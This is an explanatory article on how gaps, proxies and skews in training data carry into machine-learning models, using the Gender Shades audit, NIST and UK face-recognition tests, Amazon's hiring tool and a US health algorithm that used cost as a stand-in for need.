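# How gaps and assumptions in training data are magnified by machine learning

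## The two slogans and what they claim

Machine learning makes software by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. For example, a bank that wants to predict which borrowers will repay gives a program thousands of past loans with their outcomes. The program adjusts a formula, called the model, until its predictions match those outcomes well. The past loans are the training data. Because the model is based almost entirely on these data, their gaps and errors can carry over into its predictions.

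The slogan "garbage in, garbage out" dates from the 1950s and concerns bad records. The newer slogan, "bias in, bias amplified", means that accurate records can also mislead, and that training can enlarge a skew, a lopsided pattern such as one gender appearing in most pictures of cooking.

### Garbage in, garbage out

Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* (2022) reprints the earliest known appearance of the phrase in print, from an Indiana newspaper, The Hammond Times, of 10 November 1957. The article was about Army mathematicians and their computers, and one of the mathematicians, William Mellin, explained the phrase by saying, "If the programmer made mistakes the machine will make mistakes." He was talking about sloppy programming, but by 1961 a Virginia newspaper was applying the phrase to the information that staff fed into a naval supply computer, which is closer to how people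 use it now.

Nobody knows who coined "garbage in, garbage out." The usual candidate is George Fuechsel, who taught IBM's customers to use the 305 RAMAC, an early computer. According to Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, 'Garbage In, Garbage Out'?*, Fuechsel wrote in a 2004 blog comment that he had come up with the phrase in class in 1958 or 1959 and had always believed it was his, then added, "Did I?" In 2007 an anonymous editor put the claim into Wikipedia without a source. A book repeated it, and Wikipedia then cited the book. The 1957 article predates Fuechsel's classes, but Mellin did not claim to have coined the phrase. World Wide Words' *Garbage in, garbage out* suggests it may have been modeled on "last in, first out" and "first in, first out," which accountants already used when valuing stock.

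Early users disagreed about who was to blame for the garbage. *GIGO (1961)* (Zimmer, 2005) quotes Vice Admiral John Hayward, who told the Los Angeles Times in July 1961 that "the system is only as good as the men who operate it". That December a reader complained to the same newspaper that data-processing people had invented "Gigo" to defend themselves, when a proper system would include controls on its own input. The complaint still has some force, since *GIGO* in the Jargon File, a dictionary of hacker slang, describes the phrase as usually a reply to users who grumble about a program after feeding it imperfect input.

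The slogan rests on two assumptions. One is that faults in data are errors that somebody could in principle find and correct. A Google guide for machine-learning practitioners, which opens with the slogan, lists typical errors such as misspelled names, wrong units, missing values and mislabelled items.

The other assumption, that output is as bad as input, is often too pessimistic. Lee-St. John, Lawson and Piechowski-Jozwiak (2026), in *From Garbage to Gold*, describe a system at Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi that predicted first strokes and heart attacks from raw hospital records that nobody had cleaned by hand. The system used several thousand error-prone measurements, covered 588,105 patients, and performed significantly better than they would have expected of the standard risk model. Their explanation is that many of the measurements reflect the same underlying illness, so a model can infer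 the illness even though each measurement is unreliable. Wrong answers in the training data also do less harm than one might fear. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) cites earlier work in which image classifiers withstood massive numbers of them.

This tolerance applies mostly to random error. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) distinguishes random error, which has no direction, from systematic error, which usually has one. Random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, but errors that always lean the same way do not, so Lee-St. John and colleagues derive separate limits for systematic error.

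### Bias in, bias amplified

The newer slogan is about faults that lean in one direction, and its wording varies. "Bias in, bias out" is common, and the blog Sesquiotic has "bias in, bigger bias out", arguing that "bias is scalable, and repeated bias compounds". Others apply the old phrase to bias. In Communications of the ACM's *AI Bias*, Yeshimabeit Milner, who runs the campaign group Data for Black Lives, calls biased training data a case of garbage in, garbage out. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *The Problem with AI Discrimination* objects that the old phrase leaves out any bias that comes from the model's own design.

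The two slogans make separate claims, and evidence for one does not support the other. The claim that accurate data can mislead is easier to establish, and can be shown without machine learning. In 1985, British researchers reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer that NASA's records did not show. According to Google's guide, NASA had collected accurate readings of the low ozone levels, but its software discarded them because its designers had wrongly assumed that ozone could never fall so far.

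The claim that training enlarges a skew is stronger and harder to test. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026), for example, calls AI "not merely a mirror, but an amplifier of human bias". Judging such a claim requires knowing what happens in training.

### How training works, and why large groups count for more

Suppose a developer wants software that can tell from a photograph whether the person cooking is a woman or a man. She collects photographs, and people attach the right answer, called the label, to each one. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, often millions of them. It produces an output for each photograph, and the training program measures how far that output is from the label. The program then repeatedly makes small adjustments to the numbers to reduce the average error. Finally, the developer tests the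 model on photographs she held back. If these come from the same collection, they have the same gaps, so a good result on them proves little about how well the model works on people the collection missed.

The trouble starts with the word "average". Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, split the quantity that training lowers into two parts:

average error = (sum of errors on the majority ÷ n) + (sum of errors on the minority ÷ n)

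Here *n* is the number of all examples. If the minority supplies 3 examples in every 100, its part of the sum is usually small, and nearly every nudge mainly improves the fit to the majority. Bachoc and colleagues tested this on images, about 3% of them from the minority. They first trained a network on the majority alone, then continued training it on all the images. The network needed an average of 469 further passes through the data to settle on a solution that reflected both groups, although the numbers in this solution differed by only about 0.6% from those in the majority-only one. A developer who stops training early is left with a model close to one trained only on the majority.

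Longer training does not help when no single formula fits both groups. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, imagine a model that predicts college grades from the SAT, the American admissions test. Students in the majority hire tutors, take the test several times and report their best score, while students in the minority do not. The same score therefore predicts different grades in the two groups. If the model can fit only one group well, it will fit the majority, because that lowers the average error most.

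*Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) measures this on an artificial dataset. A model trained to lower the average error was right for 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority, while one trained to lower the error of whichever group fared worst was right for 83% and 82%. Ordinary training results in the first model because it has the better average as long as the minority makes up less than about 37% of the examples.

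### Three blind spots

A blind spot is something a dataset's makers did not examine. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) sorts the sources of harm in machine learning into six kinds, three of them in the data.

Suresh and Guttag use the term "representation bias" for cases where a group is missing or underrepresented in the training data. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A classifier trained on it did worse on some categories, such as "bridegroom", when the pictures came from Pakistan or India. This problem would remain even if every American picture were labelled correctly. A similar gap was central to Gender Shades, a well-known audit of face-analysis software. If a group makes up 5%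 of the population, even a representative sample may contain too few of its members for a model to learn much about them.

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the one of interest, and Suresh and Guttag call the problem of treating it as the real thing measurement bias. For instance, a developer who wants to predict crime may use arrests from police records, and one American health programme used patients' past costs in place of their medical need. In an example from Suresh and Guttag, an engineer finds that her smile detector misses too many women's smiles, and she improves it by adding pictures of women. Her colleague tries the same fix on a hiring model that rates women poorly, but it doesn't help because his labels are people's ratings of candidates, and the new ratings come from the same source as the old ones.

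Data can accurately record an unequal past, which Suresh and Guttag call historical bias. In 2018 women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have been accurate, but better measurement can't settle whether it would have been desirable. People usually cite Amazon's abandoned hiring tool as an example of historical bias. Milner's example is the American zip code, which credit-scoring models use. A correct zip code can still reveal a borrower's probable race, because the segregation policies of the 1930s shaped who lives where.

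Biased data does not always produce biased output. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) considers police officers who search Black pedestrians on weaker suspicion than white ones. The records show whether officers found contraband, but only for the people they searched. Searches on weak suspicion find contraband less often, so the more prejudiced the officers, the lower the risk that a model trained on those results will assign to Black pedestrians, which reverses the prejudice. A model trained instead to predict whom officers would search inherits the prejudice directly. The analysis assumes that officers record contraband honestly and act partly on information they never write down, so the reversal cannot be relied on in general. But it shows that the choice of label can determine the direction of the bias.

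### Reproduction, amplification and the baseline

A model reproduces the skew in its training data if its output is equally skewed, and amplifies it if its output is more skewed. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) and *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) use "amplification" in this sense. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of automated scoring for pupils who are still learning English, measures it as the gap between groups in the model's predictions minus the gap between them in the data, so any value above zero is amplification.

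*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) applies the measure to American data connected with COMPAS, a commercial tool for estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. A basic statistical model trained on those data increased the racial disparity in them by 20.58%. The paper also suggests that COMPAS itself probably increases the disparity at least as much, but this is an inference, since the test did not involve COMPAS.

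Researchers can compare a model's output with different baselines, including its training data, official statistics about the world, and human judgments. These baselines are not interchangeable, and researchers do not always distinguish them. Marin-Llobet and colleagues write that the outputs of language models typically exaggerate effects found in "the training data and the humans who produced it", as if that were a single comparison. They also say that outside researchers did nearly all of this work without access to the training data. Most of those studies can therefore show how models compare with people or with statistics, but the researchers could rarely test directly whether training itself enlarged anything.

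For example, the cook is a woman in 70 of 100 pictures of cooking and a man in the other 30. Suppose nothing in a picture helps the model tell which. The best it can learn is that each picture has a 70% chance of showing a woman. Someone still has to choose a decision rule that turns this probability into an answer. The model could answer in proportion, saying "woman" for a random 70 of the 100 pictures, or it could always give the likelier answer and say "woman" for all 100. For the other baselines, suppose a national survey finds that women do 60% of the cooking, and people shown the same pictures guess "woman" 80 times. Both figures are invented.

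| Decision rule | "Woman" per 100 pictures | Against the training data (70) | Against the survey (60) | Against human guesses (80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in proportion | 70 | no difference | 10 more | 10 fewer |
| Always the likelier answer | 100 | 30 more | 40 more | 20 more |

The data and everything the model has learned are the same in both rows. Only the decision rule differs, so it determines whether the model reproduces or amplifies what is in the data. The first row also shows how a model that only reproduces its training data can look like an amplifier when compared with official statistics and like a moderating influence when compared with human guesses.

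Taori and Hashimoto (2022) use almost the same example in *Data Feedback Loops*. Their pictures of female health workers are indistinguishable, but two-thirds show nurses and one-third show doctors. A model that always picks the likelier label calls every one of them a nurse, while a model that samples from what it has learned keeps the proportion of nurses at two-thirds. Image generators involve a similar choice. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) reports that changing a generator's settings can change the skew of its pictures without retraining.

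The reason to choose the rule that amplifies is that it is right more often. In the cooking example, it gets all 70 women right and all 30 men wrong, for a score of 70. Answering in proportion gets 49 of the women and 9 of the men right on average, for a score of 58. In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) proved that when the clues are weak and one answer is more common than the other, the most accurate classifier over-predicts the more common answer, and any correction lowers accuracy. They also found this pattern in a real dataset on drug consumption, where 78% of people belonged to the larger class and a standard classifier put about 90% of them there. Stronger clues reduce the conflict between being accurate and avoiding over-prediction. In a breast cancer dataset where the larger class held 63% of cases, the same type of classifier was right 94% of the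 time and over-predicted that class by only 2 percentage points.

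## Accurate data that still misled: face analysis and a hiring tool

Two failures that became public in 2018 show how accurate records can still mislead. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ were selling software that guessed a person's gender from a photograph and was wrong far more often about darker-skinned women than about anyone else. Amazon had built a program to rate job applicants, and it gave women lower ratings. As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, neither problem came from typing errors or wrong labels, so cleaning the records would not have helped.

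### The Gender Shades audit

Developers usually judge face software on a benchmark, a shared set of test photographs. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) first checked who appeared in two of these benchmarks. The US government had released IJB-A in 2015 as a geographically diverse collection, yet 79.6% of its 500 people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. In Adience, a benchmark for guessing age and gender, 86.2% had lighter skin. An earlier estimate put LFW, a third collection made up of celebrity photographs, at 77.5% male and 83.5% white. One reason for such gaps is that researchers often collect faces by running face-detection software over a large store of pictures, which leaves out people the detector tends to miss.

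Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa for darker skin and Iceland, Finland and Sweden for lighter skin. All six ranked high for the share of women in parliament. A dermatologist classified each person on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. Buolamwini and Gebru preferred skin type to race because people within one racial category can look very different and the categories change from country to country. The finished set was 21.3% darker-skinned women, 25.0% darker-skinned men, 23.3% lighter-skinned women and 30.3% lighter-skinned men.

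In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through the three companies' products. The products sorted faces only into "female" and "male", so random guessing would have been wrong about half the time.

| Share of faces misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
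| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

### How one accuracy figure hid the gap

Microsoft's product was right about 93.7% of the portraits, which sounds good enough to sell. That figure is an average in which each group counts according to its share of the test set:

(0.213 × 20.8) + (0.250 × 6.0) + (0.233 × 1.7) + (0.303 × 0.0) ≈ 6.3% wrong

The result depends on who is in the test as well as on the software. If the error rate for each group stayed the same but the groups had the shares they have in IJB-A, the sum would be:

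(0.044 × 20.8) + (0.160 × 6.0) + (0.202 × 1.7) + (0.594 × 0.0) ≈ 2.2% wrong

A product that misclassifies one darker-skinned woman in five would then score almost 98%.

Splitting the results by gender or skin color alone reveals only part of the problem. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, each little more than half the rate for darker-skinned women. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the test set but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors, depending on the product. The companies could have found this themselves, but their documentation gave no results on the existing gender benchmarks, either overall or by subgroup.

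The companies did not disclose their training data either. It plausibly lacked darker-skinned women, given the benchmarks of the time, but this is an inference. Buolamwini and Gebru add that skin colour may not be the whole cause. Darker skin may go together with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training pictures.

Later events give the inference some support. In June 2018 Microsoft announced that it had expanded and revised its training and test data and had improved the classifier. Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the audit that August and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Microsoft's improvement shows that classifying darker-skinned women more accurately was feasible, but not how much the data contributed, because the company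 changed its data and its model together. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, and found error rates for darker-skinned women of 31.4% and 22.5%, so the problem had not been fixed across the industry.

### What official tests find now

The official tests mostly concern face recognition, which is a different task from guessing gender. Face recognition software compares two photographs, scores how similar the faces are, and reports a match if the score is above a threshold the operator chooses. It can wrongly match two different people (a false match) or fail to match two photographs of the same person (a missed match). Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones.

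The *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), by the US standards agency NIST, covered 189 algorithms and 18.27 million images. According to Scientific American's *How NIST Tested Facial Recognition Algorithms for Racial Bias*, many were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify a Black or East Asian face than a white one.

Some products still have much higher error rates for some groups than for others. *Face Recognition*, a set of NIST slides (Grother, 2026), gives results for an algorithm that the company Innovatrics submitted in 2023. At one fixed threshold, it wrongly matched pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000 comparisons. The rate was about once in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under and about once in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. These are extremes for a single algorithm, and Grother stresses that algorithms vary a great deal.

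Searching a database makes such differences matter more, because the software compares one face with thousands or millions of others. In an example from Grother, a database holds 20,000 people from a group with a false-match rate of 1 in 100,000 and 80,000 people from a group with a rate of 1 in 10 million. For simplicity, false matches occur only within each group. If police search for 1,000 people from each group, none of whom is in the database, they can expect about 200 false matches in the smaller group and 8 in the larger one. The number of false matches depends on the algorithm, whom the police search for and who is in the database.

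British police have faced a version of this problem. They use Cognitec software to search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database roughly 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the full results. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people.

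At a threshold of 0.8, when the person was not in the database, the software still returned a match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, the rate again differed widely by gender, at 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated the false matches, but also some correct ones. When the person was in the database, the software ranked the right person first in 99.9% of searches without a threshold. At 0.9 it found 91.9% of these people, including 98% of Asian, 91% of white and 87% of Black people.

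Police therefore have a reason to prefer a looser setting. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully pressed to use a system they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, learned of the bias only when the results were about to come out. Its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing that we had not previously been told" in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

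The Home Office answers that a trained operator and an investigating officer must check every match before anyone acts on it. It has also bought a replacement algorithm from another company, Idemia. Its *Summary* (2025) of tests on that algorithm reports high accuracy at settings where results do not differ significantly between groups. Some of the original gap may reflect old software. The police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's product when version 5.9 was available, and Cognitec told Biometric Update (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*) that its upgrades had greatly reduced bias.

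The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested software that checks passers-by against a watchlist. It found no significant differences between groups at a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used. But only three volunteers set off a false alert at that setting, even with 180,000 faces on the watchlist, and three cases are too few to reveal a gap between groups. At a threshold of 50, where false alerts were more common, the differences were significant.

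### Poor photographs or harder faces

One objection to blaming the training data is that the photographs of some groups may be of lower quality, or that some faces may be harder for any system to tell apart.

The point about photographs is largely right for missed matches. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that these errors depend strongly on image quality. Poor lighting can leave a dark-skinned face underexposed, and a camera not adjusted for a very tall or very short person captures the face at an angle. In the Corsight test, the share of correct matches varied from 84% to 93% by place and day, slightly more than it varied between groups. But a bad photograph can itself result from an oversight. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that default camera settings often suit lighter skin better than darker skin.

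Photo quality explains much less about why false matches vary between groups. NIST finds that they vary even when the pictures are excellent, and names under-representation in the training data as one possible cause. The British volunteers all posed for the same cameras, and false matches still differed by group.

Gender Shades included a check on whether picture quality explained the errors. The portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the others, so Buolamwini and Gebru separately analyzed the 437 South African parliamentarians, whose pictures were sharp and consistent and whose skin types varied most. In this group, Microsoft's product made no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. The group included only 91 lighter-skinned people, which limits the comparison, but the other two products showed the same pattern.

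The idea that some faces are harder to tell apart is more difficult to rule out, since NIST also says that false matches arise mainly because faces resemble each other. But the faces are probably not the only cause, because algorithms do not all struggle with the same groups. NIST's 2019 tests found generally higher false-match rates for East Asians, but Grother notes that some Chinese algorithms have low rates on Chinese faces. The most likely reason is that their developers trained them on more Chinese faces. NIST cannot confirm this because it tests each algorithm without seeing how it was trained.

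### Amazon's hiring tool

Almost everything publicly known about Amazon's tool comes from one Reuters article, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on five anonymous sources who knew the project. They said that a team had been working since 2014 on programs to score applicants from one to five stars. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and taught each to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The models were trained on résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men.

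By 2015 the company had noticed that its ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to programming skills that most applicants listed, and more to verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appeared more often on male engineers' résumés.

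Amazon edited the programs to treat the openly gendered terms neutrally, and it had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Dastin's sources said the edit was no guarantee against other discriminatory ways of sorting candidates. Dastin does not say whether the preference for "executed" appeared before or after the edit, so the article does not support the common retelling that the edit failed because the software found substitutes for the gendered terms. The sources also said Amazon closed the project partly because the models often recommended unqualified people, almost at random, so a tool that rated men and women equally might have failed anyway.

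Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they looked at the recommendations. Researchers have studied in experiments how far recruiters follow such advice.

The article also does not say what label the models learned to predict, which could have been whether Amazon hired the person, how well they later performed, or something else. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman assumes the tool looked for people who resembled Amazon's existing engineers. On that assumption, she writes, "reproducing the demographics of the existing workforce is virtually guaranteed". The data would then have accurately recorded whom Amazon had chosen, and the mistake would have been to treat those choices as a measure of ability, much as the American health programme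 treated cost as a measure of need.

### How other words can replace a deleted one

Even if nobody has shown that Amazon's repair failed, there is good reason to expect such repairs to fail. In an invented example, 800 men and 200 women applied to a company, and recruiters hired 20% of the men and 5% of the women. Half the men and a tenth of the women wrote "executed" on their résumés, but the recruiters ignored the word.

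| Résumé | Men | Women | Hired | Hiring rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "executed" | 400 | 20 | 80 men, 1 woman | 19.3% |
| Does not contain it | 400 | 180 | 80 men, 9 women | 15.3% |

The word "executed" made no difference to an applicant's chances, since recruiters hired 20% of men and 5% of women with or without it. A model given each applicant's gender would learn to ignore the word, but if the developer removes gender from the data, the model learns to raise an applicant's predicted chance of being hired by four percentage points for using "executed", because the word is a clue to gender.

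More clues bring the model's predictions closer to the original disparity. Suppose a second verb has the same pattern, and using one verb does not make a man or a woman any more likely to use the other. The hiring rate is then 19.9% for people who used both verbs and 13.3% for people who used neither. With enough such words, a model could tell almost all the men from the women, and the gap in its predictions would approach the full 15-point gap between men and women. Amazon's models had some 50,000 terms, far too many for anyone to judge one by one.

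Names can work in the same way. Communications of the ACM describes an older and better documented case, in which Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found in 1988 that St George's Medical School in London had discriminated through a computer program it used for admissions. Between 1982 and 1986, the program marked down women and applicants with "non-Caucasian names". Deleting a field for ethnicity would have made no difference as long as the names remained.

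A more reliable check is to compare the ratings that men and women receive, as Buolamwini and Gebru compared error rates. This requires knowing the applicants' gender, so developers have to keep that information for testing even if they withhold it from the model.

### Different repairs, and no measure of amplification

Breaking down the results by group would have exposed both problems, but they need different fixes. If face software fails because its training pictures lack darker-skinned women, collecting more pictures of them should help, and the 2018 re-audit is consistent with that. More résumés from women would have done little for Amazon if they were labeled with the same past decisions, as in Suresh and Guttag's example of the hiring model. The company would have needed a different label, such as an independent assessment of job performance, but a company can observe the performance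 only of people it hired.

Neither case shows that training amplified a skew. Buolamwini and Gebru compared the software's answers with the correct gender labels, but they did not have the training data, so they could not compare the answers with that. A large difference in error rates can come from either a small or a large gap in the data. For Amazon, the natural test would be to compare the share of women among the top-rated applicants with their share among the successful examples in the training data. Dastin reports neither figure, and notes that Amazon did not disclose how many of its technical employees were women.

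## A health programme that used cost as a measure of need

A widely used American health algorithm is much better documented than face software or Amazon's hiring tool, where outsiders had to guess what the models had learned from. Researchers obtained the health algorithm's inputs, label and scores, along with the patients' later medical records. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients had to be considerably sicker than white patients to get the same score. The algorithm predicted future medical costs about equally well for both groups, but hospitals used those predictions to measure medical need. Suresh and Guttag call this kind of problem measurement bias.

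### What the programme offered and who got in

Many US hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes for people with complicated illnesses. Patients get dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to decide which patients to offer them to. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million Americans a year. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identifies the tool in the study as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group.

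Ideally the software would find the patients who would benefit most from the programme. But nobody can observe the same patient both with and without it, so hospitals assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Need is also hard to measure, so the developer substituted a label that insurance claims record precisely, the patient's total medical cost for the year.

The model used age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs from the previous year's claims. The developer left out race. The hospital in the study automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. For anyone above the 55th percentile, it asked the patient's doctor to consider them for it.

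There were sensible reasons to use cost. Sicker people tend to cost more to treat, and saving money was one of the programme's aims. The Society of Actuaries had also compared ten leading tools, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

### Why sicker patients can cost less

Claims record the care people received. Someone who can't easily get to a clinic or take time off work may be as ill as another patient but have much smaller bills. In an invented example, Carol and Denise are competing for the last place in the programme. Carol has four chronic conditions and sees a specialist for each. Denise has five, but she works shifts, lives far from the hospital and often misses appointments.

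| Invented figures | Carol | Denise |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 4 | 5 |
| Predicted cost | $12,000 | $8,000 |
| Actual cost | $12,000 | $8,000 |
| Rank by predicted cost | 1st | 2nd |
| Rank by chronic conditions | 2nd | 1st |

The model predicts both costs exactly, and Carol gets the place. Cleaning the records would not help Denise, because they contain no mistakes. She would get the place only if the developer changed what the model predicts. If Black patients are in Denise's position more often than white patients, the same rule produces a racial gap even though the data does not include race.

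Obermeyer and colleagues found such a difference in the real records. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 less per year. The difference was still $1,144 among patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover can't explain the difference. More likely reasons include transport, jobs, childcare, distrust of the health system and how doctors treat Black patients. In one randomised trial that the article cites, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was also Black.

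### The illness gap at equal scores

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Obermeyer and colleagues compared each patient's score with their health in the year the score was meant to predict. At the 97th percentile, the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8.

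Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, as well as higher cholesterol, than White patients with the same score. Going by earlier medical studies, the difference in long-term blood sugar alone implies a 30% difference in mortality.

To estimate how many Black patients the programme was missing, the team simulated a correction. They replaced a healthier white patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient from below it, and repeated this until the next two patients in line were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No model achieved the 46.5% figure. The swaps relied on the illnesses that patients turned out to have during the year, information that is not available when a model makes its predictions.

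### Why the usual checks missed it

Splitting the results by group, which would have worked for face software and Amazon's tool, would have made this algorithm look fair. A common test of calibration asks whether, at every score *s*,

average outcome of Black patients with score *s* = average outcome of white patients with score *s*

The algorithm predicts cost about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, and in the top 5% of scores the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. The algorithm does not predict the number of chronic conditions equally well for both groups, but a developer who tests it only against its own label, cost, will not discover this. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, call this "performance-invariant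 bias", meaning that a model performs equally well for two groups on a label that does not represent the same thing in both.

Counting how many patients of each race were selected would have been even more misleading. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those selected automatically, so an auditor who compared only these shares might have concluded that the algorithm favoured them. But Black patients were also sicker on average, with 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2 for white patients, and they were getting too few places for their level of illness.

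Doctors made the final decision on most enrolments, but they did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from each score band, at that band's actual enrolment rate, would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from each band would have given 26.9%.

### Training the same model on a different label

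Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on two-thirds of the patients and tested them on the rest. They used the same method each time, left out race and changed only the label. The three labels were total cost, avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the patients each model put in the top 3%.

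| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. This increase was much smaller than in the simulated swap, which raised the share to 46.5%, but it is the realistic measure of what a new label can do. The new model was better at finding sick patients and worse at finding expensive ones, so whether it is less accurate depends on which patients the hospital wants to find.

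The company repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The company and the researchers planned to build on this in a future version of the product.

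### Harm at scale without amplification

There is no clear sign that the algorithm amplified the skew in its training data. The skew was already in the label, which was cost, and the algorithm's scores closely matched the costs of both Black and white patients. At equal scores, Black patients cost 3% to 4% more than white patients, so the algorithm slightly underestimated their costs, but this difference is small compared with a 26% gap in illness.

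The cut-off may have enlarged the skew, just as always choosing the likelier answer did in the cooking example. Checking this would require comparing the Black share of patients with the highest predicted costs with the Black share of those with the highest actual costs, but the article does not give the second figure. Even if the cut-off did enlarge the skew, that could not explain why Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

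The harm was large because many hospitals relied on the same assumption. A doctor who confuses cost with need affects only her own patients, and her colleagues may make different mistakes. When hospitals across the country buy software that uses cost to measure need, the errors all go in the same direction and do not cancel out.

New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth that its algorithm "compounds the already-unacceptable racial biases that black patients experience". In everyday language that is fair, since people who had received too little care were then less likely to get extra help. This harm to patients could occur even if training did not enlarge any disparity in the data. The study did not test for a feedback loop, in which missing out on the programme would also lower patients' recorded costs and a later model would learn from those costs.

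### If every label is a proxy, what makes one defensible?

UnitedHealth replied that the study had confirmed its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This is true, but hospitals were using the scores to choose patients for extra care, not to plan their budgets. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, argue that a measure can only be adequate for a particular use, and that cost is not an adequate stand-in for need where groups have unequal access to care.

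A more serious reply is that any other label would also have been a proxy. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that there is no single, precise way to measure health, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls measurement bias inevitable. A count of chronic conditions, for example, usually misses those that no doctor has diagnosed. Adebamowo and colleagues warn that the data may record an untested patient as healthy. The same problem can affect a model's inputs. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* mentions a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury helped to predict strokes. These have little to do with strokes, but they identify people who use a lot of health care. A label based on diagnoses therefore probably still understates the needs of people who see doctors less often, though by less than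 cost does.

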